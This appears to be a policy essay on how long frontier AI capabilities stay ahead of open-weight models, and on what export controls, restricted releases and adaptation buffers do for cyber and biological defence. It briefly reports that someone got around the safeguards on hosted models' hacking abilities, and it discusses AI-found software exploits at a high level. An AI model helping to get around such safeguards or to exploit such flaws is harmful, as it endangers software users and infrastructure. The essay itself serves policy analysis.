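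Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. By its measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Leading AI companies have been increasing their share of computing power. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

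Comparing these copies with human workers is much harder. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of about 7 million digital workers, while a calculation based on the human brain's computing power gave about 100,000. Neither figure means the copies could replace that many people, because there are still many tasks AI can't do at all.

### A lag in months as a gap in capability

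A lag in time can be converted into a gap in capability:

gap = speed of the frontier × lag

If the frontier advances 15 index points a year, a model four months behind it trails by 5 points. By Epoch AI's original rule of thumb, that gap means frontier models can handle tasks about twice as long. The table shows the gap at different rates of frontier progress. The slowest rate is the one Epoch AI found for models that do not reason at length, and the fastest is hypothetical.

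| Speed of the frontier | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2 points | 3.5 points | 6 points |
| 15 points a year | 5 points | about 9 points | 15 points |
| 30 points a year | 10 points | 17.5 points | 30 points |

Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 don't fit this formula exactly. Its researchers Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that open-weight models lagged by four months, which would imply a gap of about 5 points, but the average gap was 8. The main reason is their generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. On scores alone the lag was six months, which at 14 points a year is 7 points.

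A constant lag puts users of open models at a greater disadvantage when progress speeds up. If progress doubled in speed and open models remained four months behind, the gap in points would double. The lag would stay constant if followers mainly need time to learn and repeat a method. If they mainly lack computing power, the gap in points might stay constant instead, and faster progress would then shorten the lag.

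### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could speed up only the leaders. Pilz and colleagues note that if AI became good enough at improving chips and algorithms, the largest investors could run the most automated researchers. These researchers' discoveries would make the investors' computing even more efficient.

The lag is usually measured by looking back to when the leader was at the followers' current level. If the leaders suddenly accelerated, this would understate how long others had to wait. Suppose followers start 5 points behind, everyone is improving by 14 points a year, and automated research then doubles the leader's speed to 28 points a year. After a year, the gap is 19 points. The leader was at the followers' current level eight months earlier, but at their unchanged speed, the followers would need sixteen months to reach the leader's current level.

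Researchers now appear to rely heavily on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. This doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries. Usage can also rise because agents work longer on the same problem, or because staff don't pay for them.

The capabilities of released models show no such acceleration. Epoch AI describes the frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. In Hong's tests of real work at Epoch AI, even the two most capable models fell short of the standard for an employee. Neither result rules out an advantage inside the AI companies, because a research assistant can be useful without meeting that standard and the companies may have better unreleased models.

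Even if automated research works well, a leader's advantage could be limited because testing ideas requires chips, which faster thinking does not supply, and because rivals can buy access to many of the same agents. A leader would gain most by keeping its best research model to itself, or by having far more computing power to run it and test its ideas.

### Unpublished methods

Developers can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but it published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished advances to spread only through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

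Nobody has measured how much keeping algorithms secret delays wider access, but we can estimate how much it could. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. If algorithms also improve 3x a year and everyone can use them, the cost of a fixed capability falls a thousandfold in 4.6 years. If outsiders' algorithms improve only 3x every two years, the same fall takes 7.3 years. If outsiders get no new algorithms, it takes 17 years.

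The last case is unrealistic, because developers outside the leading companies make discoveries too. OpenAI had not published its method for o1-preview, but DeepSeek matched the model four months after its release and then publicly described its own approach. Secrecy delayed others by four months at most in this instance. It would work better for improvements that outsiders don't know exist, or that show their value only in runs too large for outsiders to try.

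### Controls on chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In March 2024, Scharre estimated that developers without access to new chips would be two to three years behind the frontier. He projected that by 2027 they would have to pay about ten times as much for the same training run.

The estimate assumed that everyone could still use new algorithms and that the controls worked perfectly, which they have not. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for sale in China under the rules at the time.

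Chinese developers' best open models have trailed the frontier by months rather than two to three years. The controls have probably delayed these developers by no more than that gap, unless they would otherwise have taken the lead. Scharre's calculation could still be right, because Chinese developers had better chips than he assumed and may have saved money through distillation.

The controls may have had more effect on how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July, possibly because it was short of chips, though a sudden rush of customers could force any company to do the same.

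In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that, for the first time, put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule delayed nothing because the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main requirements took effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

### Restricted release

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and ordinary subscribers got Claude Fable 5 about nine weeks later. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes Fable as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos. The full hacking abilities have stayed restricted for much longer. In November, more than seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, organisations still had to apply to use its successor.

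Other developers shortened the effective delay. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in some kinds of hacking about two weeks later. Open-weight models probably matched it at attacking simulated networks after five to seven months.

Anthropic's decision to limit access to partners can't explain most of the wait for a downloadable equivalent, because the weights would have stayed private even if Anthropic had sold access to everyone. Limiting access may still have slowed rivals a little by giving them fewer chances to collect the model's answers for distillation. It also gave the partners time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

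### The June 2026 export control

On 12 June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to provide Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that somebody had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

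A second letter, on 26 June, let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Those partners had lost access for two weeks, and Fable 5's users for nineteen days.

The order affected only hosted access, and people could still download other models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the first letter. In late June, Axios reported that a popular ranking of models for web development placed GLM-5.2 second to Fable 5, which nobody could use at the time. The Japanese company Sakana AI had a system that switches between publicly available models. It advertised the system as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and claimed that it could perform as well as Mythos.

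Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems, although many European countries were American allies. Frontier AI would be harder to duplicate, but a foreign government that fears another shutdown can keep an open-weight model, and the chips to run it, as a backup.

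The June order was also the first time the United States used export controls to stop access to a running AI model. Another order that month set up a permanent process for the government to review frontier models before release. Even short reviews could regularly delay the public release of the newest models.

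## What depends on the length of the delay

When a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability, only its developer and a few chosen users have access to it. The delay before others get access is roughly the time governments have to prepare. They can warn people and fix the worst weaknesses in four months, and with seven years they could also replace old equipment and agree on common rules with other countries.

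### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Toner studies AI policy and is a former member of OpenAI's board. In her account, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can do it. It ends when the ability is widely available. So

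buffer = warning before the capability appears + lag until it is widely available

Suppose researchers see a capability coming six months ahead, and open-weight models match it six months after it first appears. Defenders then have a year to prepare. If their defence takes eighteen months to install, attackers have six months to exploit the weakness.

Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends. She supports modest delays in the spread of new capabilities, including the current pattern in which the newest models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also wants better forecasts, and praises companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

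She does not think governments can stop the spread for good, because the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Her argument covers only deliberate misuse of a fixed capability, not controls on who can build the most advanced models or the danger that people lose control of an AI system.

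### What society can do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new capability to the damage it causes into five steps. Somebody develops the capability, more people get it, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policies for advanced AI are meant to influence the development or spread of a capability. Adaptation means reducing the damage without changing either. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

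| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make staff names and addresses harder to find | Cooperate with other countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Initial harm | Train staff, and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and fix flaws in software |
| Remedy | Wider damage | Mix false documents with the real ones | Give hospitals backup power, and practise restarting the grid |

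To adapt, a society has to assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Carrying out the response can take far longer than the other steps. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. A buffer of a few months may end before a legislature has voted on any funding.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, and they recommend releasing frontier models in stages to give society more time to adapt. They expect controls to weaken as smaller and smaller developers become able to train advanced models.

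### The case for nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that defenders can keep up, arguing in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A new pathogen can spread while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many existing viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies often run software with known flaws for years or decades. Some cannot interrupt service to install a fix, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business.

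Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They propose tracking advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, protecting model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and making hosted models refuse dangerous requests. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

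The LessWrong essay that predicted a cheap AI scientist takes a similar position. It describes a "nonproliferation window", in which a dangerous capability exists but few can afford it. It compares AI to cryptography, which the American government largely controlled while it required expensive machines. The government lost that control once personal computers could run strong encryption. That loss turned out well because encryption mainly protects people, but the essay predicts that AI will make some weapons cheap, so losing control of AI in the same way could be disastrous.

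Toner would use the delay to prepare for a capability's spread. The essay proposes using it to set up lasting enforcement, possibly by the United States and China together. It accepts that secrecy and export controls can only delay the spread, because researchers elsewhere eventually make the same discoveries.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no AI ingredient that is as hard to get around. A discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat AI controls and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared. Governments that insisted on nonproliferation would also have to keep extending the controls, from open weights to hosted access and perhaps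 to what researchers may publish.

The best answer to Kapoor and Narayanan is that some defences may take longer to build than any buffer lasts, as Toner acknowledges. Hospitals and power companies might be unable to overhaul their security in time, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. If one attack could kill millions, even a few months' delay is valuable, even if the capability spreads later.

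The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports short delays for the same reason. The camps disagree about how long controls can delay the spread of capabilities and whether defenders can catch up in that time.

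The answer depends on the capability. Open-weight developers want their models to have skills such as programming, and for these, lags of several months favour Toner's approach. Controls are more useful for capabilities that every developer is willing to withhold, which might include expert help in making a pathogen, because the delay could then last years.

### From having a model to doing harm

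A capable model doesn't immediately enable someone to cause a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skills learned mainly by working in a laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested how much AI helps with the practical work of producing a virus. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and gave them laboratory tasks that resembled that work. The main outcome was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group.

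The trial found no sign that the models of mid-2025 could quickly turn novices into competent virologists. But it can't rule out a substantial effect, because only four people in one group and five in the other succeeded. The 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though those differences could be due to chance.

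Since then, the frontier has risen by more than 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and there seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models. The result also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack, or about a group that could keep trying for years.

Hacking requires much less besides the model than making a biological weapon does. An attacker doesn't need a laboratory, and an AI agent can do much of the work. A criminal group could therefore start using a newly published model within days, while a group that wanted a biological weapon would still have most of the work left to do.

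### Four months, two years and seven years

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on many tests in 2026. Outsiders waited two years for a model comparable to GPT-3. A group with $100,000 that has to train its own version of a $1 billion model would wait roughly seven years. The table gives rough judgements of what each delay would allow.

| Delay | Software patching | Screening of DNA orders |
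|---|---|---|
| Four months | Large software makers search their code and fix the worst flaws. Many companies install the fixes. | Suppliers that already screen orders tighten their checks on customers. |
| Two years | Organisations automate the testing and installation of updates. Hospitals and small utilities get money and staff for security. | National laws require every supplier to screen, and trusted experts test whether it works. |
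| Seven years | Utilities replace much of the equipment that cannot take updates. | Most supplier countries adopt common rules. New vaccines and stockpiles cover some of what screening misses. |

Four months is enough time for well-funded software makers to fix many security bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes this partly to better ways of directing the models and filtering their output. A software maker without that experience would probably progress more slowly at first.

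Users then have to install the fixes. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024. Four months is nearly three times the median, but many organisations take much longer than the median. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that they often have to test that a patch won't crash their systems, then shut those systems down to install it.

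Some buffers are much shorter than four months. In Z.ai's own tests of how well models build attacks, its open-weight model GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave its security partners a two-week head start. That is enough time to find some flaws, but only a third of the median time companies take to install a fix.

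Clearing the backlog of old flaws is also not enough, because attackers can use each new fix to find the flaw it repairs, as Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment with Firefox showed. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but that protects users less if a model can work from the fix alone.

A head start on the capability gives software makers time to change how they deliver updates. Once attackers have it, the makers have to deliver every later fix quickly. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that Epoch AI urges makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Epoch AI's failed attempts against Chrome cost about $100,000, so strong defences still make a difference, though a better model might succeed.

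Over a seven-year delay, software repair might become automatic. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and fix flaws in running programs without waiting for the vendor. This would help most where a vendor is slow or has gone out of business. But equipment that can't be interrupted would still be hard to repair, and some of it has already gone unpatched for more than seven years.

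DNA screening depends less on the length of the buffer, because governments can start it before a dangerous model exists. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence belongs to a known pathogen. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend screening, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a precedent for the checks AI companies should make.

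President Biden's executive order on AI already included screening rules, so governments would not have to start from scratch. Getting every supplier to comply would take longer, since a buyer refused by one company can try another. Screening also can't stop someone who obtains dangerous material without ordering it, so Toner also lists disease monitoring, protective equipment and drugs that work against many viruses. A government could buy masks within four months, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years.

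### The cost of restricting too much

Governments that overestimate the danger of spread may keep useful models from people who would use them for defence. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which ordinary customers could use, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla delivered the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In biology, Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of viruses to stop terrorists could also hinder students and scientists who study disease.

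Restricted release also requires someone to choose which defenders get help. A large software company is an obvious choice because its fixes protect so many people. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are often poorly defended. If they get no help during the buffer, they may be no safer when it ends.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. At its release, Claude Fable 5 passed requests on several sensitive subjects to a weaker model. Users were notified of these switches, except in cases of suspected distillation. Anthropic apologised after researchers complained, and made the hidden switches visible two days after the release. The episode shows how easily a host could give some customers worse answers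 without their knowledge.

The Stimson Center also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from security. While the US government was tightening its control of frontier models, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. But a government can restrict models and pay for better security at the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that one policy caused the other.

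Kapoor and Narayanan have a plausible explanation for why governments often don't combine restrictions on AI companies with better security. A president can restrict a few companies fairly quickly, while better security takes legislation, funding and cooperation among thousands of organisations. Restrictions can therefore seem more practical even when they achieve less.

Past attempts at control also give reason for caution. The American government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export, then relaxed its rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders made them a standard tool. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were sometimes painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major websites. These examples are weak evidence about biology,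 where defenders can't protect everyone by sending out a software update.

The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The time open-weight models take to catch up suggests how long such a restriction should last. Once an equally capable model is free to download, attackers can use it, so withholding the closed model mainly hurts defenders who follow the rules.
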